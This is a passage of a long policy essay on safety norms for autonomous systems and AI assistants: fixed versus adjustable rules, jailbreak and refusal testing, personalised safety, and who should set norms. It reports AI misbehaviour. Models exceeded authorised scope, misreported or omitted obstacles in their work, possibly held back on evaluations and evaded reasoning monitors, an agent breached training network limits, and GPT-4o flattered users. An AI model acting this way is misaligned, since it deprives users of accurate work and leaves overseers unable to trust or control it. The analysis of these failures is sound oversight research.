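Even a well-informed adult cannot meaningfully consent to a fault she cannot notice. She can judge whether she prefers a target of 100 or 140, but she may not be able to tell that her sensor is reading 180 when her glucose is 90. Missing readings are easier to handle. After 20 minutes without sensor data, Omnipod 5 gives no more than a preprogrammed background dose, according to an earlier clearance on Innolitics. A plausible but wrong reading might not trigger any such response. This makes a good case for giving patients a wide choice of targets while keeping strict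 norms for sensors, connections and software.

Supporters of home-built systems can reply that anyone may inspect the code, while companies keep commercial algorithms as trade secrets, as a paper listed by Stanford Health Care points out. Open code helps outsiders find errors, but most patients can't check it themselves and have to trust those who can. A certified manufacturer must also have a plan for investigating complaints and reporting injuries.

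Future controllers may leave patients with fewer chances to catch a mistake. In July 2026, Tidepool submitted to the FDA a second version of its app, designed to give some larger doses automatically. It is also planning a trial of a third version that would handle meals without the user entering them. This could prevent harm from late or forgotten entries, which are common, but it would remove a moment when the patient can look at a recommended dose and decide it is wrong.

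## AI assistants with fixed limits and adjustable behaviour

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions, drafts documents and increasingly carries out whole tasks for its user. Like the software in an insulin pump, it lets users adjust its behaviour within limits. The companies that build assistants set most of those limits themselves. Bad medical advice from an assistant harms the user who asked for it, and help with a weapon could kill strangers.

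### Rules that users can and cannot change

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. It contains rules that neither users nor developers (businesses that build products on the model) can override, and defaults that they can. OpenAI explains in a separate article that every instruction has an authority level, and that when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Guidelines have the lowest level, and a user can override them without saying so. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

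Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* serves the same purpose for Claude, and Anthropic also uses it in training. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own responses using the document's principles. Most of the text explains aims and reasons, but a short list of "hard constraints" applies whatever the user asks. Anthropic says fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore limits them to a few high-stakes behaviours.

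The two companies draw the line in similar places:

| | OpenAI's models | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: weapons | No help with making a bomb | No meaningful help with a bioweapons attack |
| Fixed: children | No sexual content involving minors | No sexual material involving children |
| Adjustable: harshness | A user can ask for a roast | A user can ask for blunt, unsoftened criticism |
| Adjustable: language | A request for a pirate's voice permits swearing | A user can ask for crude language |

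Claude's users can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, as long as there are no signs that they are in danger. They cannot remove this condition, just as the care robot's user cannot remove the one in its fall rule.

Not every rule that binds the user is a minimum safety norm. A recipe website can restrict its assistant to cooking, and a visitor can't make it help with her tax return, even though that would hurt nobody. Some rules also protect the company that developed the assistant. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the constitution's transparency but notes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of users' interests. An assessor would need to separate the rules that protect third parties from the rest, because only those rules can justify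 overriding a user for other people's sake.

A fixed rule is one that a user cannot change by asking, but the company can still apply different rules to different people. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. Before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that a group of testers would be the first to get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. The drawback is that OpenAI has to decide who is a trustworthy security researcher, who is dangerous and who is under 18, and it will sometimes be wrong.

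### Personalisation within bounds

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in a 2023 preprint, *Personalisation within bounds*. It has three tiers of rules for language models, the systems that generate an assistant's text. Governments set restrictions that nobody can lift, such as a ban on material depicting child abuse. The assistant's provider may add its own, such as a rule against writing erotica. Users can tailor the assistant's behaviour within both sets of restrictions.

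Their 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, gives the reasons. Hundreds of millions of people with different beliefs and manners use these models, but a small number of developers and researchers choose the norms for all of them. Personalisation could make the models more useful and reduce the dominance of one culture's values. Without bounds, it could also lead to large-scale profiling and loss of privacy, and reinforce people's biases. The article leaves open where the bounds should lie and who should decide.

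The main difference from the companies' documents is that the state writes the top tier. A law has more democratic authority than a company's rulebook, at least where citizens can vote out the people who wrote it. But an assistant would also have to enforce a law against criticising the government. A provider that refused would be putting its own norms above the state's, which the three tiers were meant to prevent.

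Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an assistant's behaviour should be based not on preferences but on standards suited to its social role, which everyone affected should help to negotiate. A good accountant, for example, does not change her standard of honest bookkeeping for each client, even if the law would let her. On this view, the middle tier should determine most of the assistant's behaviour, and users would choose little more than style.

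Kirk and colleagues could reply that an assistant has many roles. The same person may use it as a tutor in the morning and a drinking companion at night, and she is usually the best judge of which she wants. This reply works well for tone and subject matter, but less well for harms that build up across many users, such as political polarisation, which Kirk and colleagues list among the risks. A news summary written from the point of view of the user's party may harm no one. But if 20 million people ask for such summaries, they may lose the shared facts they need to argue with one another, and a limit on individual answers would not prevent this.

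### Testing the limits

One way testers check an assistant's limits is with a dangerous-capability test, which measures what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Testers might switch the safeguards off and give the model problems in virology or hacking. The result helps the company decide how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far.

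A refusal test measures whether a model refuses the requests it should refuse. A model that refused everything would get full marks, so Röttger and colleagues (2023) built XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For example, a model should explain how to kill a Python process, because this only stops a computer program.

Adversarial testers look for ways past the limits, known as jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though they were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked across requests for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. That would stop many casual users, but a determined group could spend a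 day on it.

The statistics are less favourable than for cars. If a model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests, the calculation used earlier for driverless fleets shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. At that rate, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Attackers can also learn from each failure and share what works, so a low failure rate on a fixed list of requests gives little protection against them.

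Outside evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. In one variant, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous biology, which let testers see whether the model itself would refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of that variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The variants with all their safeguards had refused throughout.

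This result was useful because it exposed a weak layer that the other layers had hidden. But the second version passed a test that OpenAI knew the first had failed, so it would be worth trying requests that OpenAI had not seen. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access, and OpenAI released the model four days later. RDW, by comparison, spent more than 18 months on Tesla's driver assistance.

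Evaluators can also disagree about the same model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the system card, the report OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI's tests suggested little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. The blogger suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back. This is a guess, although OpenAI did report more signs that the model could recognise evaluations. OpenAI also found that in some tests the new model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings weaken the evidence from every other test, because good behaviour in an evaluation matters only if it continues afterwards.

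OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it expanded its account of the limitations to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Certification would also require someone to say what the assistant is for. The UN regulation limits a driverless car's approval to stated roads, speeds and weather. Khlaaf observes that general-purpose models usually have no such limits, and that nobody can assess their risks properly because they have so many possible applications. She proposes defining these limits, known as operational design domains, for AI as well. An authority could then assess an assistant as a tool for summarising hospital letters, for example, without judging it as a tutor, a programmer and a source of legal advice. The proposal suits specialised products better than ChatGPT,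 whose appeal is that people can use it for almost anything.

### Measuring fit

Researchers who study fit need to know what different people want, so they collect preferences instead of forbidden requests. The best-known collection is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from an assistant. They then talked to the models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and scored the answers.

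People's backgrounds affected what they talked about and which models they preferred, so the ranking of the models depended on who took part. Suppose 60 people score assistant A at 80 and assistant B at 60, while another 40 score A at 30 and B at 70. A company that must give everyone the same assistant should choose B, which averages 64 to A's 60. If each group gets its favourite, the average rises to 76. A company that asked only the first group would choose A, leaving the other 40 people with an assistant they score at 30.

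PRISM records what people liked at the time, which may differ from what benefits them. A participant can easily judge whether an answer about immigration is polite, but she may not notice that a figure in it is wrong. The participants also knew they were taking part in research, so they may have raised more controversial subjects, and fewer private ones, than they would at home.

Personalisation benchmarks test whether a model uses what it knows about someone. For *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues wrote 3,000 pairs, each consisting of a user's preference and a later question to which it applies. A user might mention that she is afraid of flying and then, after talking about other things, ask for holiday ideas. When only ten turns of conversation separated the two, most of the models took the preference into account less than 10% of the time unless the researchers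 prompted them to do so.

People often reveal preferences without stating them, which makes those preferences harder for an assistant to identify. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences, most of which the model has to infer from long conversations. Leading models chose the right answer between 37% and 48% of the time. A small model trained for the task reached 53%, and a version that kept a short, readable memory of each user reached 55%. These scores are for 2025 models, and current ones may do better. Checking answers is also easier in the benchmark than in real life, because its designers know what their simulated users prefer.

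Results on limits and results on fit need to be judged differently. A model that remembers a user's tastes in 55% of cases may still be useful, and the user can correct it in the rest, but a model that refuses to help with bioweapons in only 55% of cases would be disastrous. The average is informative for fit, while the worst case matters more for the most serious limits. Combining the two into one score could let a model with a charming manner rate well despite giving dangerous answers.

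### When an answer is safe for only some people

Some answers are safe for one person and dangerous for another, but refusal tests generally treat an answer as either dangerous or harmless, whoever receives it. Suppose a man asks an assistant for a plan to fast for 16 hours a day. The plan carries little risk for most healthy adults, but it could make his glucose dangerously low if he injects insulin and doesn't adjust the dose, and it could bring on a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia.

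In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators, only some of whom knew the user's circumstances, rated how safe the advice was for users with different degrees of vulnerability. For highly vulnerable users, the same responses scored 5 out of 7 ("safe") from evaluators who knew nothing about the user, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") from those who knew the circumstances. The study was exploratory, but it makes a strong case against relying only on evaluators who know nothing about the user.

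*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life, written with and without the user's background. Including the background raised safety scores by 43.2% across six leading models. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 widely used models often failed to act safely by standards specific to the user. Their answers improved when they first reasoned about the risks to that person.

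Getting the necessary information from users is difficult. Kempermann and colleagues also tested prompts that included the details users said they would realistically disclose, but this did not significantly improve safety. This is compatible with the 43.2% improvement, because Wu and colleagues supplied a full background, while real users tend to leave out details whose importance they don't see. The man asking about fasting may not realise that his insulin is relevant. Wu and colleagues therefore built an agent that asks users for the information it needs. It asked an average of 2.7 questions per user and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

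A uniform minimum can therefore miss harm to a small group. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the fasting plan and 100 of them use insulin. An assessor who checked the plan against the typical user would pass it, and 100 people would get advice that could put them in hospital. Refusing everyone would protect those 100 but deny the other 9,900 a plan that was fine for them. A warning on every answer would be less restrictive, but people soon stop reading warnings.

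The better solution is a uniform rule that takes account of the user's situation. It might require an assistant to ask about diabetes medicines, pregnancy and eating disorders before it gives anyone a fasting plan. Everyone then gets the same protection, though the answers differ from user to user. An assessor could test this by simulating users with each condition and checking that the assistant asks before it gives a plan. Like the exceptions to the care robot's rules, the rule covers only conditions that someone has thought to list. It also requires people to tell a company about their health.

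### Flattery and the loss of privacy

An assistant that knows its user well can tell her what she wants to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said that the assistant's memory of a user could sometimes make flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

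Later research suggests that the effect is common but uneven. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested how models behaved with and without this context. Models tended to agree with users more when they had the context, and short profiles of remembered details about the user had the largest effect. With such a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's excessive agreement rose by 45%. Context made models echo a user's political views more only when they could infer those views. The sample is small, but the conversations are more realistic than invented ones.

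Ratings can be a poor measure of fit when an assistant flatters its users, because people may rate flattery highly. A woman who shows an assistant her business plan may give its praise five stars, then wish a year later that it had told her about the missing costs. In that case the praise was a poor fit overall, but a developer who trains on the ratings would never learn this. Asking her again after a few months would provide better evidence, but would be slow and expensive.

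A stored profile can also leak. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gives models profiles of invented users, each with more than 100 personal details, and sets tasks for which only some of those details are appropriate. An assistant writing to a landlord may need the user's income but has no reason to mention her depression. Models revealed up to 69% of the details they should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed only 0.1% after one task but 9.6% after 40 tasks, and running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1%. An assessor who tested only single tasks would have missed most of this leakage.

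An assistant's memory can create a conflict between a user's safety and her privacy. If the assistant forgets that she takes insulin, it may give her dangerous advice, but if it remembers, it may tell her employer. Asking for such facts only when they matter, then discarding them, reduces the conflict. Users who would rather not repeat themselves could choose to have the assistant remember more. However, a user should not be able to waive the limit on what it remembers about other people, such as her sister's divorce or her colleague's illness, because they never agreed to be in her profile.

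### Staying within what the user authorised

Assistants now act as well as talk, which raises the question of how far a user's permission extends. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon for under £400. It finds nothing at that price and buys a £600 ticket with her saved card. This is a failure of fit, because the assistant spent her money against her instructions. If it instead logged in to her brother's account to use his discount, it would affect a third party, and her permission would make no difference because the account belongs to him.

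An assistant's authorised scope therefore has two boundaries. The user sets the inner one and may move it, for example by raising her budget. The outer one follows from other people's rights, so she cannot move it. An assistant that ignores the inner boundary is unlikely to respect the outer one reliably, since both require it to recognise where its permission ends.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. One reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests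 the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 tasks, and the user would approve of the obvious workaround in 90 of them. The agent would interrupt her 100 times if it always asked and overstep 10 times if it never did. A personal setting could let her choose how often it interrupts her about her own files and money, but a minimum safety norm could still require it to ask, or stop, before it does anything irreversible or uses something that belongs to someone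 else.

The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a launch over behaviour that many customers might not have noticed. The standard the company applied is less clear, because the press reports give no failure rates. Outsiders can't tell whether the model overstepped in one task in ten or one in ten thousand. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could have decided differently without breaking any published threshold for scope.

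An outside test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows why independent evidence is useful here. OpenAI said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. But according to Mint, AISI found that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations that did not touch any real system. Both claims may be true, because a model can respect its scope more often in everyday work and less often in a hacking exercise. A buyer who read only OpenAI's summary would not have known this.

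OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In its system card, OpenAI says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving acting on a user's behalf, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. For example, a programming agent might fail to run half of a program's tests and hand over the code without mentioning it.

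This weakness resembles Jain's second complaint about GPT-6.1, but OpenAI's published comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether the problem has shrunk since September. thezvi is pessimistic even about the unchanged scores, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve and that the models take on harder work. Because of omissions like these, the user can't tell whether the work is what she wanted, and an investigator who relies on the agent's own account can't tell whether it stayed within its limits.

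Some limits, such as network restrictions, can hold even when a model misjudges what it is allowed to do. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline found a gap in those restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after it had cut off their internet access, Bloomberg reports. A user can set such limits too. If she gives her assistant a prepaid card with £400 on it and no access to her brother's account, it cannot buy the £600 ticket or use his discount, however it interprets her request.

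## Who sets the norms

Suppose the elderly woman with the robot that fetches things now wants it to record everyone who visits her. Money has gone missing from a drawer, and she also wants to replay conversations she has half forgotten. The recordings would show her grandson, her carer and the neighbour with a key, none of whom chose the robot. A minimum safety norm could forbid the recordings, allow them on conditions or leave the decision to her.

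Nobody can consult everyone a machine might affect, so someone has to choose the norms on their behalf. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) treats who may legitimately choose as a separate problem. Governments, standards bodies, private verifiers and panels of ordinary people all have some claim to that role. Companies, including developers of AI assistants, also write rules, but a company that sells recording robots is badly placed to decide what visitors should put up with.

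### Regulators and treaty bodies

A regulator has legal authority to stop a sale or fine a manufacturer. Courts can overrule it, and voters can replace the government it answers to. *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) divides the control of a complex system into three layers. Engineers design and analyse the system, and managers decide what kind of system to build. Governance, which includes regulation, standards and society's expectations, sets the acceptable residual risk (the risk that remains after precautions). The governance layer is needed partly because a single company controls too little. An electric car maker, for example, doesn't decide how a country generates its electricity.

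Treaty bodies can extend a norm across borders, as the UN did for driverless cars, but their mandate is less direct because citizens can influence them only through their governments.

Regulators' main weaknesses are that they are slow and need the industry's knowledge. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed sensitive uses, such as sifting job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts. A manufacturer that releases a new version every six months would release eight between the Act becoming law and August 2028. When regulators act, they often depend on the applicant for evidence, as the Dutch authority partly did with Tesla.

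Existing law partly answers the question about the woman's recordings. EU data protection law exempts what people do purely in their private or household lives, which probably covers recordings she makes and keeps in her own flat. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice, applying an earlier law with the same exemption, ruled that it didn't cover a Czech man's home security camera that also filmed the street and the house opposite. If the robot sends its recordings to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can't rely on the woman's exemption either.

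Recording laws differ among American states. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires the consent of everyone in it. In New York, a person may record a conversation she takes part in, but not one between two visitors while she is out of the room. A robot would therefore need to determine where it is and who is talking. A visitor can enforce these rules only if she finds out that the robot recorded her.

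### European standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Manufacturers need a more precise requirement, and much of that detail will come from harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts each standard and submits it to national members for comment and a vote, a stage called the enquiry.

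After publication, the European Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard then gives a presumption of conformity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong.

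A company may ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but that takes more work and the result is less certain. Most companies will probably follow the standard, which gives it much of the force of law even though it is optional. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the public interest in free access to the disputed ones outweighed the reasons for keeping them behind a paywall.

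EN 18286, the first of the AI standards to come into use, became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers the company's own procedures for quality management, so following it creates no presumption that the company's AI system is accurate or fair. Standards closer to the system's behaviour are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft at the enquiry stage in May. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, entered its enquiry the same month, with publication planned for January 2027.

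The case for standards bodies is their expertise. About 200 people registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Few ministries could employ that many specialists. But consensus among so many people takes time, and the committee fell behind. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a delayed standard could skip the usual formal vote if its enquiry was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary. They also gave a smaller group the task of finishing the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that these changes could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reports.

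A more basic criticism is that engineers and companies end up deciding questions of rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, examined the committee's 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant had asked the Commission about transparency in the two organisations and the range of experts on the committee. Any organisation can in principle seek a seat through its national standards body, but a large company can pay an engineer to attend for years, while a small charity usually can't.

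Defenders of the system can reply that lawmakers have already decided the question of rights, for example by banning discrimination, and that engineers only work out how to measure it. But the choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose a program sifts applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each group qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified but rejected | 20 of 500 | 30 of 500 |
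| Unqualified but accepted | 30 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

A standard that compared overall accuracy would show no difference, but one that compared wrongful rejections would show that qualified women were 50% more likely than qualified men to be rejected. Statistics can't determine which comparison matters. Similarly, van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be judged acceptable but doesn't fully settle the principles for judging it. The risk management standard will therefore have to supply some of those principles or leave each company to choose its own.

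Harmonised standards under the AI Act may never cover the woman's recordings, because a robot that only films visitors probably isn't a high-risk system, but ISO's draft standard for service robots has clauses on data protection. Engineers on a standards committee are the right people to decide how bright a recording light must be for someone with poor eyesight to notice it, or how quickly the robot can delete a clip, but they have no special authority on whether the neighbour may refuse to be filmed. A parliament could decide that visitors must know they are being filmed and may refuse, and let the committee set the requirements for the light.

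### Private verifiers under state oversight

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different division of labour in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators write the detailed rules, check their clients and compete with one another for business. The government checks the regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

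A private regulator is attractive because it can pay engineers more than a ministry can and rewrite a bad rule within weeks. The scheme works best if the government can measure outcomes soon enough to act on them. For example, a regulator of delivery robots might have to keep injuries below a set rate, which a city could check within a year. Catastrophes are much harder to use as a measure, because a regulator whose clients have had none for three years may be strict or just lucky.

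Two American states have adopted parts of this idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois enacted SB 315:

| | SB 813, California | AB 1405, California | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for expert verifiers | A public registry of AI auditors | A yearly outside audit |
| Whom it binds | Verifiers that want the designation | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law | Large developers of the most advanced models |
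| Key date | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 |
| Main sanction | Loss of the designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire an independent verification organisation or undergo an audit before developing or running an AI system in California. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which organisations qualify as verifiers, considering their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

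The bill was much more ambitious at first. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of its drafts. In the earliest version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have set up a state commission. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards based on legal requirements and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond them. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source.

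The signed law has neither the commission nor the presumption. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. This gives developers less reason to pay for verification, but it is better for anyone hurt by a certified system. A company in Europe gains its presumption by following a standard that the European Commission has reviewed, whereas in California it would have gained one by satisfying a private body that it had chosen and paid.

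AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The summary of the signed law mentions only a broader ban on audits by anyone whose interests or relationships could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, so it may be harder to catch an auditor who hopes to work for the company a year later.

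Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor must be competent in the safety of such models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

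The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes itself. The law lists what the framework must cover, including how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. A company with lenient thresholds could therefore pass its audit every year. The fines are also small for companies of this size. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* caps a first penalty at $1 million, 0.2% of the revenue at which the duty begins.

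### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A company that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. Many investments with top ratings later collapsed.

California and Illinois both ban fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct financial incentive to pass a client. But a verifier can still worry about losing next year's contract. A verifier that fails one of four equal-sized clients may lose a quarter of its income.

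Shopping for a verifier can also work when every verifier is honest. Suppose each has an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. A company that submits a faulty system to five verifiers then has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), and it can show the public a certificate from a reputable verifier without disclosing the failures.

A state could prevent this by making companies register each assessment before it starts and publish the result, as many countries require for drug trials. California doesn't require this. Under SB 813, verifiers must report annually on their methods, governance and funding, but not on how many systems they failed. Illinois requires developers to publish a report every year, which makes a bad one harder to hide. Morrison Foerster's summary doesn't mention any rule against replacing an auditor before the report is finished.

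None of these laws would do much for the woman's neighbour. Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, such as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In California, the robot's manufacturer could hire a designated verifier to look at privacy, but doesn't have to. The neighbour is not a customer of the manufacturer or the verifier, so competition between verifiers gives neither a reason to consider her. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, she would depend on the government to make informing visitors one of the required outcomes.

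### Asking the public

People who must live with autonomous systems have a claim to help write the norms, and two AI companies have asked the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, what rules an AI assistant should follow. Participants used an online platform, Polis, to vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

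Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike and can score each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agree. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the woman's robot and fall into a group of 800 and a group of 200:

| Statement | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner may record visitors without telling them | 70% | 10% | 58% | 0.07 |
| The robot must tell visitors before it records | 90% | 80% | 88% | 0.72 |

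The first statement would win an ordinary vote but scores very low because the smaller group rejects it. This is useful when writing minimum norms, since the people most exposed to a risk are often a minority.

The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution for training a model. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test that covered nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The two models performed about equally well on language and maths tasks, people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar.

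The effect on Anthropic's products was smaller. In 2024 the company said it had added a principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The experiment showed that a public process can produce usable rules, but the company could still decide how many to adopt.

OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, compared public views with the Model Spec, a set of rules the company had already written. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts about contested subjects and explained their choices. Their rankings largely agreed with the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and left others out. For example, it kept its restrictions on tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting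 adults.

OpenAI may well have been right about political content, but the participants had little authority. The company chose the questions, recruited the people and decided which disagreements mattered. An elected body could give such a panel more power by promising in advance to adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why it would not.

Seeking consensus also gives the least guidance on the questions that divide people most. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers left out a statement that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither had enough agreement. For the woman's robot, that is roughly the choice between her neighbour's privacy and her own freedom at home. In the invented vote above, the two groups agree that the robot should tell visitors, but the vote doesn't settle what should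 happen if a visitor objects.

### Fair principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers should look for principles people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into machines. Even a designer who had the right answer would have no authority to impose it on everyone else. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles, and each can be applied to the recordings.

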